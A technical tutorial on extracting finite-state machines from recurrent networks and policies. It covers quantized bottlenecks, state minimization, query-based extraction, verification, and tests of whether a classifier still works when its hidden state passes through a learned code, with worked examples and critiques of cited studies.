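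To extract a Moore machine from a trained network, Koul and colleagues record its hidden states, train a quantized bottleneck network on them, insert the bottleneck into the recurrent loop, retrain if this lowers performance, tabulate the transitions between codes, and merge equivalent codes. They designed the method for policies, which are networks that choose an action at each step of a game or control task. A policy with a fixed set of actions is in effect a classifier that gives an answer at every step.

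### Training the three-valued units

A quantized bottleneck network is a state autoencoder that rounds its code:

z = round(E(h)), ĥ = D(z)

Each output of the encoder E lies between -1 and 1 and is rounded to the nearest of -1, 0 and 1. Koul and colleagues chose three values because a person might be able to read them as negative influence, no influence and positive influence.

An ordinary tanh unit rarely produces the middle value, because tanh is steepest at zero and its outputs tend to move away from there during training. They therefore use a different activation:

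φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

At x = 0 the two terms have slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, so the curve is flat there. For large x the curve approaches 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Inputs between about −0.80 and 0.80 round to 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh.

Rounding also blocks the gradient. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.4, which rounds to 0, but the decoder would rebuild the state better from a 1. Raising the activation to 0.41 still gives 0, so the error does not change. The gradient is therefore zero, and training does not raise the activation. The straight-through gradient solves this by ignoring the rounding during backpropagation. If y is the activation and z its rounded value, training uses ∂L/∂z in place of ∂L/∂y. The activation then rises step by step until it passes 0.5, and the code changes to 1. The straight-through gradient is not the true gradient of the error, so following it may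 not lower the error, but Koul and colleagues found that it worked well in practice.

Training the autoencoder was very fast in their simpler tasks, because it handles each hidden state separately and doesn't have to learn about the order of events. Training a network with discrete memory from scratch was much harder, and they never got one to play Atari games well. This is a practical reason to train an ordinary network first and make its memory discrete afterwards.

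### From the bottleneck to a table

An unmodified network passes its hidden state directly to the next update. After insertion, the state goes through the bottleneck first:

z_t = round(E(h_t)), h_(t+1) = F(D(z_t), x_(t+1))

The next state now depends only on the current code and the next symbol. Both come from finite sets, so the modified network is a finite-state machine, although possibly a very large one. The readout should also receive D(z_t), so that each code has exactly one label. If the inputs are images or sensor readings, a second quantized bottleneck network must discretize the input features too.

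Recording codes without inserting the bottleneck can help an analyst find which distinctions the code has lost, because they can show up as conflicts in the table. Suppose strings that end in one zero and strings that end in two zeros get the same code. In the unmodified network, adding a "0" to a string with this code will sometimes lead to acceptance and sometimes to rejection, so the table will contain a conflict. Once the bottleneck is inserted, the network itself loses the distinction, so the conflict disappears and the network gives wrong answers instead.

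Small reconstruction errors can also grow from step to step, because the network uses each reconstructed state to compute the next. If performance drops, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the modified network on the recorded sequences to match the original network's full probability distribution over actions. This was much more stable than training it to match only the chosen action. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the resulting finite-state machine describes the fine-tuned network. Before using it to describe the original, the analyst should compare the two networks' outputs on new sequences.

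The analyst then runs the modified network on many sequences and records each code, the next symbol, the code that follows and its label. The transition table has one row for each distinct code and one column for each distinct symbol. Some combinations of code and symbol may never occur in the recording. If the alphabet is small, the analyst can fill these gaps by decoding the code and running one update with the missing symbol, then doing the same for any new codes.

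### Merging equivalent codes

The table usually has more codes than the task needs. Suppose that a network for strings without "000" produced these seven codes.

| Code | When it occurs | After a 0 | After a 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Nothing read yet | c3 | c2 | Accept |
| c2 | String ends in 1 | c4 | c2 | Accept |
| c3 | The string is "0" | c5 | c2 | Accept |
| c4 | One zero after a 1 | c5 | c2 | Accept |
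| c5 | Two zeros at the end | c6 | c2 | Accept |
| c6 | Failed, last symbol 0 | c6 | c7 | Reject |
| c7 | Failed, last symbol 1 | c6 | c7 | Reject |

Minimization begins by grouping all codes with the same label, then splits a group whenever the same symbol takes its members to different groups.

1. The labels give two groups, {c1, c2, c3, c4, c5} and {c6, c7}.
2. After a 0, c5 moves to the rejecting group and the other accepting codes do not. The groups become {c1, c2, c3, c4}, {c5} and {c6, c7}.
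3. After a 0, c3 and c4 move to c5, while c1 and c2 stay within their group. The groups become {c1, c2}, {c3, c4}, {c5} and {c6, c7}.
4. Neither symbol now separates the members of any group, so the procedure stops.

The four groups are the four situations that every correct classifier has to distinguish. The discarded differences, such as whether a 1 came before the single zero, can't affect any later answer. The smaller machine therefore gives every string the same label as the seven-code machine.

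Minimization also preserves mistakes. Suppose a rebuilding error sent c4 to c3 instead of c5 after a 0. The machine would then wrongly accept 1000, and the procedure would end with five groups. A few such errors can make a simple network look complicated.

### Seven string languages

Koul and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, using GRUs with ten units and training strings of 1 to 50 symbols. The table gives the number of codes they observed and the number of states left after minimization. The machines were 100% accurate except where the table gives a lower figure.

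| Grammar | Accepted strings | States needed | 8 code units | 16 code units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only ones | 2 | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 3 | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of zeros after an odd run of ones | 5 | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 4 | No "000" | 4 | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 |
| 5 | Even number of zeros and even number of ones | 4 | 192 → 115 (96%) | 316 → 4 |
| 6 | Numbers of zeros and ones differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 100 → 12 (98%) | 518 → 11 (99%) |
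| 7 | Zeros, ones, zeros, ones, where any block may be empty | 5 | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |

Grammar 5 shows why the width of the code matters. Eight units allow 6,561 codes, far more than the four states the language needs. The eight-unit machine probably went wrong because the autoencoder, which was minimising squared error rather than the number of wrong answers, gave the same code to some hidden states that the classifier needed to keep apart. More codes were observed with 16 units, but they merged into exactly the right four states.

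An analyst should therefore begin with a fairly wide code, because minimization can remove unnecessary distinctions but can't restore lost ones. A large minimized machine with imperfect accuracy suggests that the code is too narrow. The drawback of a wider code is that the minimized machine may still be too large to read. *Program Machine Policy* (2023), which reuses this extraction method, treats the width as a compromise between keeping the machine simple and losing little performance.

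The failure on grammar 6 has a different possible cause. The GRU was only 99% accurate, so a machine that described it exactly would make the same errors and could not be the correct three-state machine. It is unclear whether the 11-state machine makes those errors, because it was also 99% accurate on the language but could be wrong on different strings. The test set is also small, since a network with no errors on 100 strings could still be wrong on about 3% of others.

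### Atari policies

Atari games are a harder case because the inputs are images and nobody knows the correct machine in advance. Koul and colleagues trained policies with 32-unit GRUs on six games. They used code widths of 64 or 128 units for the hidden state and 100 or 400 for the image features. To record more varied states, they let each policy play normally for a random number of steps and then replaced some of its actions with random ones. The ranges below cover the four combinations of code widths.

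| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | Observed codes | States after minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | Not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | Not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

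Pong needed three states in three of the four combinations and kept its perfect score. In Breakout, fine-tuning recovered only about half of the original score. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the modified policy did not press it and the game timed out. The autoencoder had reconstructed these rare states poorly. If such states make up one step in 2,000, even a large error on them hardly changes the average reconstruction error. A classifier may have the same problem with a rare class or an unusual phrase, so the analyst should measure the error separately for those cases.

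Using two bottlenecks can cause further errors. Koul and colleagues inserted bottlenecks with four code units each into a policy for an artificial control task. The policy remained perfect with either bottleneck alone, but with both it scored 98%, and the minimized machine had 50 states instead of the correct ten.

The small Atari machines seemed to show how each policy used its memory. In Pong, each observation led to the same next state whatever the current state was, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy did not need memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so it played a fixed series of actions regardless of what was on the screen, which is called an open-loop policy. The Freeway policy always moved up.

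### When minimization hides the strategy

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, argue that minimal machines are a poor starting point for detailed interpretation. Minimization preserves the machine's outputs but merges states without regard to what they mean to a person. In Pong, for example, one minimal state combined moments of play that looked quite different. One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and moved through them in a fixed order, whatever the observation. After minimization, it had 19 states, and the next state depended on the observation in all of them.

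Gaps in the transition table probably contributed to this. These games were deterministic, so a policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation plays the same game every time and visits few combinations of state and observation. The Pong tables had about 380 rows and 370 columns, or about 140,000 possible entries. Koul and colleagues minimized the machines with a method for incomplete tables, which can merge two states if their actions and known transitions do not conflict. If two states have the same action but never receive the same observation, they have no transitions to compare, so the method can merge them.

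The conclusion that Pong needs no memory is therefore uncertain. With a 32-unit code, Danesh and colleagues obtained an unminimized Pong machine of 383 states in which the next state never depended on the screen. This machine relied only on memory but scored 21, the same as the minimal machine that relied only on observations. In a deterministic game, the current image and the history of play may each be enough to choose the right action. Starting the policy from unfamiliar positions would better test which one it uses.

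Danesh and colleagues keep the full machine and simplify only the way they draw it, using four reductions.

- Sequence reduction replaces a chain of states without branches with a single arrow that shows the chain's length.
- Loop unrolling straightens out loops that the policy goes around only once per visit, because they look like choices but are not.
- Parallel reduction replaces several arrows between the same two states with one.
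- Startup and termination reduction does the same for periods when actions have no effect, which a person has to mark.

The states that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points. The number of decision points also depends on the autoencoder. A Space Invaders policy had 102 with a 32-unit code and 35 with a 64-unit code.

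To interpret a decision point, they compare two observations that lead to different branches and measure how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the observations' codes. In one Pong machine, the policy chose between three loops once per round, responding to a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between even and odd rounds. The important pixels were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so one could easily infer that the policy was choosing a shot based on the position of the ball.

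Danesh and colleagues used functional pruning to test whether such choices mattered. At each decision point, they removed the branches one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, they sent it down the most frequently used one instead. They kept each removal if the score fell by no more than a set tolerance.

In all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. The same was true of policies trained with a second learning algorithm. The attention maps correctly showed that the policies responded to differences on the screen, but explanations that treated these responses as useful strategy were wrong for these games. Danesh and colleagues compare such a policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or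 even number.

This result depends on the games being deterministic. As the researchers acknowledge, any deterministic game has an open-loop solution, although a trained policy need not reduce to one. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole from a random starting position, pruning reduced six decision points to two, which depended sensibly on the pole's speed and angle. A Lunar Lander machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points after pruning. In randomised versions of the Atari games, most states appeared in only one playthrough, and the method did not produce a readable machine.

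An analyst can use functional pruning on a classifier by redirecting a transition and checking whether the answers change. The test sequences need to include situations where that transition affects the answer. If no test string contained "000", the analyst could redirect the transition to the failed state without changing any answer.

### Clustering and queries

Researchers were extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks long before quantized bottlenecks. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the clustering approach to work by Giles and colleagues in the early 1990s. The analyst groups nearby hidden states, treats each group as a state of the machine, and records how the network moves between groups. When a group has conflicting transitions for the same symbol, the 2026 method chooses the most common one and uses a splitting procedure to resolve the conflict.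 The paper applies this approach to transducers, which turn one string into another. It also cites Casey's 1996 proof that if a network robustly learns a language that a finite-state machine can recognise, the network must organise its states to correspond to that machine.

Clustering may be unnecessary if different input sequences produce identical hidden states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies a streaming parity task and begins with a separate machine state for every input sequence. When two sequences produce the same hidden vector, every further symbol will affect them in the same way, so the paper treats them as one state. In an ordinary GRU, two vectors may be close without being equal, so the analyst still has to decide how close they must be to count as the same state.

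Choosing the groups in advance can be difficult. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tested an older method that cuts each unit's range into equal intervals. With two intervals per unit, 50 units give 2^50 possible groups. The method had not produced a complete machine after 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

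Their own method uses L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from queries about strings. L* treats two strings as belonging to the same state until it finds an ending that gives them different answers. In the "000" language, for example, adding 0 to 10 and 100 gives different answers. Once the answers are consistent, L* proposes a machine and requests a string that the machine and the network classify differently.

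No one can check every string, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed machine with a rough grouping of the network's hidden states. When the two disagree about a string, they run the network on it. If the proposed machine is wrong, L* uses the string to correct it. If the grouping is wrong, they split one of the groups and continue. Every state in the resulting machine is needed to explain the network's outputs on strings it was actually run on, but the procedure does not guarantee that the machine matches the network on all others.

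The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars from two-layer GRUs with a hidden size of 100, taking less than two seconds for each. Since this included grammar 6, the language itself does not prevent extraction. But the GRU trained on grammar 6 was 99.94% accurate, so the comparison does not show that queries would have worked better than a bottleneck on Koul and colleagues' less accurate GRU.

Queries also find errors that ordinary tests miss. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method soon found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". But the method could not extract a good machine from this network. After about three minutes it proposed one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings.

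The query method describes the network's answers well but its hidden states only indirectly. To match the machine's states to hidden states, the analyst has to run the same strings through the machine and the network and compare the states they reach. A quantized bottleneck assigns a code to each hidden state directly, but its quality depends on the recorded sequences. It is reasonable to use both methods. If the two resulting machines give different answers to a string, running the original network on that string shows which machine is wrong.

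Standard L* handles only two labels. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends it to machines with more than two. The paper applies this extension to transformers, but the algorithm uses only the model's outputs, so it should also work for recurrent classifiers with several classes. Large alphabets are another problem, because L* tries every symbol from every state. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, present a method for very large or infinite alphabets, such as the real numbers.

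### Proving properties of the machine

We can prove things about a finite-state machine that would be very difficult to prove about the network itself. For example, a program can check whether a machine rejects every string of any length that contains "000". In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) use quantized bottlenecks to extract machines they can check in this way, for decision problems where the policy can observe only part of its situation. They combine the extracted machine with a mathematical model of the environment, and a model checker calculates the exact probability that the policy meets a requirement.

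In one of their examples, three positions look identical. A machine that has one memory state and always moves up reaches the goal with a probability of only 1/3. A machine with two memory states can alternate between up and down and meet the required probability of 0.9.

If a machine fails the check, Carr and colleagues examine the situations that caused the failure. If the policy's choices there are nearly random, they train the network on more examples. If the choices are definite but wrong, they add code units. (One passage in the paper reverses this rule, but the worked example matches this version.) The guarantee applies only to the extracted machine in the modelled environment, so it does not cover the original network or errors in the model.

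*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses of quantized bottlenecks. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the transitions can't be random, and the straight-through gradient is biased. The paper's alternative has one unit for each memory state and learns the probability of moving to each one. During training, it uses a Gumbel-softmax layer, which approximates a random choice while letting the gradient pass through. The analyst sets the maximum number of memory states directly.

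Machines with three memory states often performed nearly as well as the original policies. On a network-control problem with 117,000 states, the policy scored −12.56 and the machine −12.71. The gap was larger on some harder problems. For one of them, Hudák and colleagues trained the same kind of imitating network without the discrete layer, and it matched the original policy, so the gap came from the limit on memory rather than a failure of training. The same comparison would be useful when a quantized bottleneck gives poor results.

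Their method learns only from the policy's observations and actions, which is a disadvantage for interpretation. The resulting machine may produce the same actions as the original network even if its memory is organised quite differently. A machine with three memory states can therefore show that three are enough for the task, but not that the network's hidden states form three groups.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, come closer to a proof about the network itself. They train small recurrent networks to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on a grid. Networks trained to add numbers of up to three digits also worked on 5,000-digit numbers, the longest they tested. They extract finite-state machines by grouping nearby hidden states, and prove that these machines follow the correct procedure for inputs of any length. Extending the proof to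 the networks requires further assumptions about the stability of their hidden states, which Papazov and colleagues support with experiments. Without these assumptions, small changes in the hidden state could accumulate over a very long input until the network no longer followed the machine.

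## Testing whether the classifier still works through the bottleneck

A plot of two coordinates or a table of transitions leaves out part of the hidden state, and the classifier may depend on that part. Insertion tests this directly by making the classifier continue from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the state.

### A code that keeps 99% of the variance and loses the label

Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, both symmetric around zero. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and the label is the sign of the second. The one-number linear code that keeps the most variance stores the first coordinate and keeps 100/101, or 99%. Every rebuilt state has a second coordinate of zero, so the classifier gives every input the same output and is right half the time. A code that stored the second coordinate instead would keep 1% of the variance but preserve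 every label.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. It makes the two variances equal, so principal component analysis (PCA) chooses between the coordinates arbitrarily. A nonlinear autoencoder trained on squared error has the same weakness, because that error is calculated without the label.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a feedforward network on 32 binary inputs both to copy one input and to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both tasks perfectly, but the copied input accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of that layer, the network still copied the input perfectly, but its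 odd-or-even answers fell to chance. Those answers rose above chance only with four or more components.

Each feature determined exactly one of the two answers, so the difference in variance did not reflect a difference in importance. The difference shrank when the network was trained on the odd-or-even task first, so part of it came from the order of learning. The variance along a direction therefore depends partly on training history, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of what the network uses.

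### Agreement, accuracy and KL divergence

Agreement is the share of inputs to which the classifier gives the same label with and without insertion. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so an analyst can use any sequences.

Measuring the change in accuracy requires correct labels, and it can hide disagreements. Suppose a two-class classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 sequences. If insertion turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays at 90%, but 100 predictions have changed, so agreement is only 90%.

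KL divergence also detects changes that leave the label the same. If the original classifier gives class c the probability p_c and the modified one gives it q_c, then

KL(p || q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

Suppose insertion changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The label stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.23 nats, and a slightly larger error might have changed the label. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.31 nats, so a report has to state the direction.

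The analyst should calculate all three measures separately for each class and for rare cases. If 20 of 1,000 sequences belong to a rare class and insertion changes the label of every one of them, overall agreement can still be 98%.

Sequences that differ from those used to fit the code also need a separate score. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket. They simplified one attention layer by projecting the vectors that control it onto a few singular directions. With four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns seen in training. On patterns absent from the training data, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made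 different predictions.

The size of the gap also depended on the kind of prediction. In transformers trained to complete Java code, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and 61% in an unfamiliar programming language. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords. Another simplification made the bracket network slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested strings, but it still failed to describe the original because it didn't reproduce some of the original's errors.

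These experiments simplified attention in transformers, so the percentages do not carry over to recurrent classifiers, but the same kinds of test apply. The obvious additions are tests on sequences longer than any in the recording and on unusual combinations of familiar words.

### Inserting once or at every step

The easiest test inserts the bottleneck once, after the last element, and applies the readout to the rebuilt state D(E(h_T)). This shows only whether the code contains what the readout needs. Inserting it once at an earlier step also tests whether the code contains what later updates need. The most demanding version inserts it at every step, as in the extraction of a finite-state machine:

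ĥ_(t+1) = D(E(F(ĥ_t, x_(t+1))))

The three versions can give very different results. Suppose a perfect classifier accepts strings without "000", and the code records only "accept" or "reject". The decoder turns "accept" into the state for a string that doesn't end in zero, and "reject" into the failed state. The table gives the agreement over all 256 strings of eight symbols.

| Insertion | Strings with the same label | Agreement |
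|---|---|---|
| After the last symbol only | 256 | 100% |
| After the fourth symbol only | 236 | 92% |
| After every symbol | 149 | 58% |

Inserting the bottleneck after the fourth symbol changes the answer for 20 strings, such as 11100011, whose only run of three zeros crosses the middle. Inserting it after every symbol keeps resetting the count of zeros, so the classifier accepts every string and agrees with the original only on the 149 strings without "000". A code that distinguished all four situations would score 100% in each row.

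For an LSTM, the analyst has to reconstruct both the output vector and the cell vector from the code. If the original cell vector passes to the next step, it can restore information that the code has lost and make the code seem better than it is. The same problem arises when a network has several recurrent layers and the analyst reconstructs only one of them. Reconstructing only part of the state is still useful for locating a problem, but it does not test a code for the whole state.

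### How errors grow

Let e_t be the distance between the original state h_t and the state ĥ_t of the network with the bottleneck inserted. When both networks read the next symbol, the distance between their states can change by at most some factor L, the largest factor by which one update can stretch the distance between two states. The bottleneck then moves the modified state by at most ε, its largest reconstruction error. These two effects add up at worst, so the distance is at most

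e_(t+1) = L e_t + ε

If both networks start from the same state, then e_0 = 0, and repeating this rule gives

e_t = ε (1 + L + L² + ... + L^(t-1))

For ε = 0.01, the bound has the following values.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | Settles at 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Grows by 0.01 per step |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | Grows exponentially |

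The same reconstruction error can therefore be harmless in one classifier and ruinous in another. The bound is a worst case, and the true error may be much smaller. For a GRU with ten units between -1 and 1, two states can't be more than 6.3 apart, so a bound of 11.6 gives no information. The bound can also be too low, because ε has to hold for the states that the modified network visits, and these may differ from the recorded states on which the analyst measured it.

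Classifiers that accumulate evidence are a difficult case because they can also accumulate reconstruction errors. In the line attractors that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found, an error across the line fades within a few steps, but an error along it persists, as if the network had read a word that wasn't in the review. These persistent errors are also the ones that affect the answer, because the line is nearly parallel to the readout weights. With a time constant of 1,000 words, the same error added along the line at every step grows to about 160 times its one-step size over a 175-word review.

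For such a classifier, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. With L = 1, fifty independent random errors of 0.01 along the line typically add up to about 0.07, because many of them cancel out, while fifty errors in the same direction add up to 0.5. A decoder trained on squared error tends to produce errors in the same direction, because it pulls extreme states towards the mean. The analyst can detect this by averaging the change in the class scores, U(D(E(h)) − h), over held-out states. Strongly positive and strongly negative states need separate averages, because they are pulled in opposite directions and the changes would otherwise cancel out.

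A discrete code can lose the evidence altogether. Suppose it allows positions 0.2 apart on the line, and a mildly positive word moves the state by 0.05. Rounding after each word returns the state to its previous position, so a hundred such words have no effect. If the analyst inserted the rounded state only at the last step, the state would move by no more than 0.1, and the analyst might not notice the problem.

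Rounding helps classifiers that move between a few separate situations. As long as the original and modified states have the same code, the decoder returns the same vector for both, and the distance between the two states falls back to at most ε. This may explain why most of the string classifiers Koul and colleagues tested kept perfect accuracy with the bottleneck inserted at every step and no further training.

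Koul and colleagues also tested a task in which the policy had to change actions on a fixed schedule without any useful observations, so its memory had to count the steps. The policy kept a perfect score with three of the four combinations of code widths, but its score fell to 78% with the fourth, which had the most code units. A single wrong action made the whole episode count as incorrect.

### What to compare the result with

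Whether 90% agreement is impressive depends on how well simpler replacements do. The following comparisons should use the same sequences and insert the replacements at the same steps as the bottleneck code.

- The mean state replaces every state with the average of the recorded ones, which removes all information about the sequence. If the classifier labels 90% of messages "not spam", the mean state may reach 90% agreement on its own.
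- Deletion sets the state, or one part of it, to zero. In a network that starts from zeros, deleting the whole state amounts to starting again at the next word. Deleting one part shows how much the classifier depends on it. If deletion hardly changes the output, a successful replacement of that part is weak evidence.
- A random code of equal size might consist of ten random weighted sums of the units, with a decoder fitted by least squares. The states of the sentiment networks varied mostly along two or three directions, so ten random sums would preserve most of that variation. Good results from a trained code of width ten would then owe little to its training.
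- PCA of equal width shows whether the nonlinear encoder adds anything.

The mean state also provides a scale for the KL divergence. If the mean state gives 0.50 nats, PCA gives 0.08 and the autoencoder gives 0.05, then PCA's divergence is 84% lower than the mean state's and the autoencoder's is 90% lower. Reporting both percentages shows how close PCA comes to the autoencoder.

### Replacing single memory updates in WriteSAE

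WriteSAE, a May 2026 preprint by Young, uses deletion and random replacement as comparisons. It covers recurrent language models, which choose among many thousands of possible next tokens, so its figures do not estimate how well a bottleneck would work in a classifier.

Most of the experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with a type of recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head stores its memory in a matrix S of 128 by 128 numbers. At each token, the update is

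S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

The forget gate α_t scales down the old memory. The factor in brackets removes some of what the memory already holds under the key k_t, and the last term writes the new value v_t under that key. Later tokens read the memory by multiplying it by a query vector. The last term is a column of 128 numbers multiplied by a row of 128 numbers, so 256 numbers determine all 16,384 entries, and the matrix has rank 1 unless it is zero.

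Young gave each direction in the sparse autoencoder the rank-1 form of a write to the memory matrix and called these directions atoms. An ordinary sparse autoencoder could treat the matrix as one long vector, but each of its directions might then mix many writes. Young's autoencoder has 2,048 atoms and rebuilds each matrix from the 32 most active. It is still trained mainly to minimize squared reconstruction error.

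For the replacement test, Young took positions where the autoencoder had active atoms and chose the most active atom at each. Young subtracted the model's own write from the memory, added the atom multiplied by its activity, and let the model continue. Young then measured the KL divergence between the model's final distribution over next tokens and the original one. One comparison run deleted the write, and the other replaced it with a random atom multiplied by the same activity.

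The atom gave a lower KL divergence than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions from one head in each of three layers. The table gives the median KL divergences.

| Layer | Atom | Deletion | Random atom | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Young gives the ratio of the medians for atom, deletion and random atom as 1 : 2.70 : 4.90 and states that it holds in layers 1 and 17. The table supports this ratio only for layer 9. The ratios for layers 1 and 17 are about 1 : 1.4 : 1.7 and 1 : 1.4 : 1.9. Writing a random atom did more harm than writing nothing, so deletion is the harder comparison to beat.

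Doing better than deletion is also a much weaker result than preserving the model's output. In layer 9, the model's top choice of next token still changed at about 40% of positions with the atom in place, compared with 63% to 70% after deletion. The size of the effects is uncertain because the preprint reports median KL divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual atoms, hundreds of times smaller than the pooled 0.40, and does not explain the difference.

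Another comparison shows that the success in layer 9 depended little on the rank-1 atoms. Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the flattened matrix and used the largest rank-1 part of its reconstruction as the replacement. This beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for the WriteSAE atoms. In Mamba-2, another recurrent language model, the WriteSAE atoms did better, beating deletion at 82.9% of positions compared with 76.3% for the ordinary autoencoder. In a larger test on Mamba-2, the atoms beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

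The test failed in several other models. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of that for the smaller model. The two errors may not be comparable, since the models' memories can differ in size. Even so, a low error did not guarantee a good replacement, and Young concludes that the training objective should include alignment with the writes.

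The result was 48.3% in DeltaNet, a version without the forget gate, and 45.3% in RWKV-7. The DeltaNet failure is surprising because some of its atoms pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the model's writes. Young's explanation is that the ungated memory keeps accumulating, so the atoms match the average direction of many writes rather than the particular write being replaced.

The forget gate also determines how long a replacement error lasts. If two runs differ only in the memory of one head, subtracting their update equations cancels the new write and leaves the old difference multiplied by α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T). With keys of length 1 and β_t between 0 and 1, the new difference is at most α_t times the old one, so we can use α_t as L. If the gate were 0.95 at every step, at most 8% of an error would be left after 50 steps.

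Young used the same reasoning to predict how a small change in memory would alter the score of a later token. In layer 9, the predictions had an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect). The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but in the appendix Young fits the factor containing the gates to the measured effects, so the 0.98 does not show how well the formula predicts effects in advance. In Mamba-2 and the 4B model, R² was slightly negative, which means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average change.

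All these figures come from replacing one write at a time, so errors from successive replacements could not build up. In a broader test, Young replaced writes in all 16 heads of layer 9, and the model's perplexity rose by 0.76%. The individual atoms also differed greatly between training runs, so a successful replacement does not show that an atom is a stable unit of description.

### Training the bottleneck on the outputs

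If a bottleneck fails these tests, the analyst can train it to preserve the classifier's outputs. The analyst freezes the classifier, inserts the bottleneck, and adjusts only the encoder and decoder to reduce the KL divergence between the original outputs and those produced with the bottleneck. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, this would make the code store information about the second coordinate.

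In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small, a transformer language model. The table compares three autoencoders for the same layer, chosen because they degraded the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| What the autoencoder learned to match | Active features per token | Increase in the model's loss |
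|---|---|---|
| The layer's own vector | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| The output and the vectors in later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

Output-based training needed less than half as many active features as ordinary training. But the vectors in later layers were then much further from the original ones, so the model may have reached similar outputs through different computations. The features also varied considerably between training runs. Adding the error in later layers to the training loss largely solved both problems, though it required a few more active features. Both output-based methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

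Classifiers have an additional problem, because their outputs contain so little information. With two classes, a bottleneck trained on the outputs at the last step can store just the difference between the class scores and reach a KL divergence of zero, without showing anything about how the classifier arrived at that difference. The analyst therefore needs to insert the bottleneck at earlier steps during training. A recurrent version of the loss with later layers would be

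loss = KL(p || q) + λ Σ_(s>t) ||h_s − ĥ_s||²

Here t is the insertion step, and the sum covers the states after it. A code that dropped the number of trailing zeros would have a high loss under this rule, because the classifier would move to the wrong states as it read more symbols.

Once the bottleneck has been trained to match the outputs, a low KL divergence on similar sequences is a less convincing test. Braun and colleagues defend optimising KL divergence, arguing that a good explanation should account for the network's performance. That is a reasonable aim, but the bottleneck then has to be tested under different conditions, such as on longer sequences or at steps where it was never inserted during training.

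### Giving rare states more weight

Errors on rare states, like those that lowered the score in Breakout, need a different remedy. A simple option is to multiply the error on those states by a fixed weight. If they make up one step in 2,000, a weight of 100 raises their share of the total weight from 0.05% to 4.8%.

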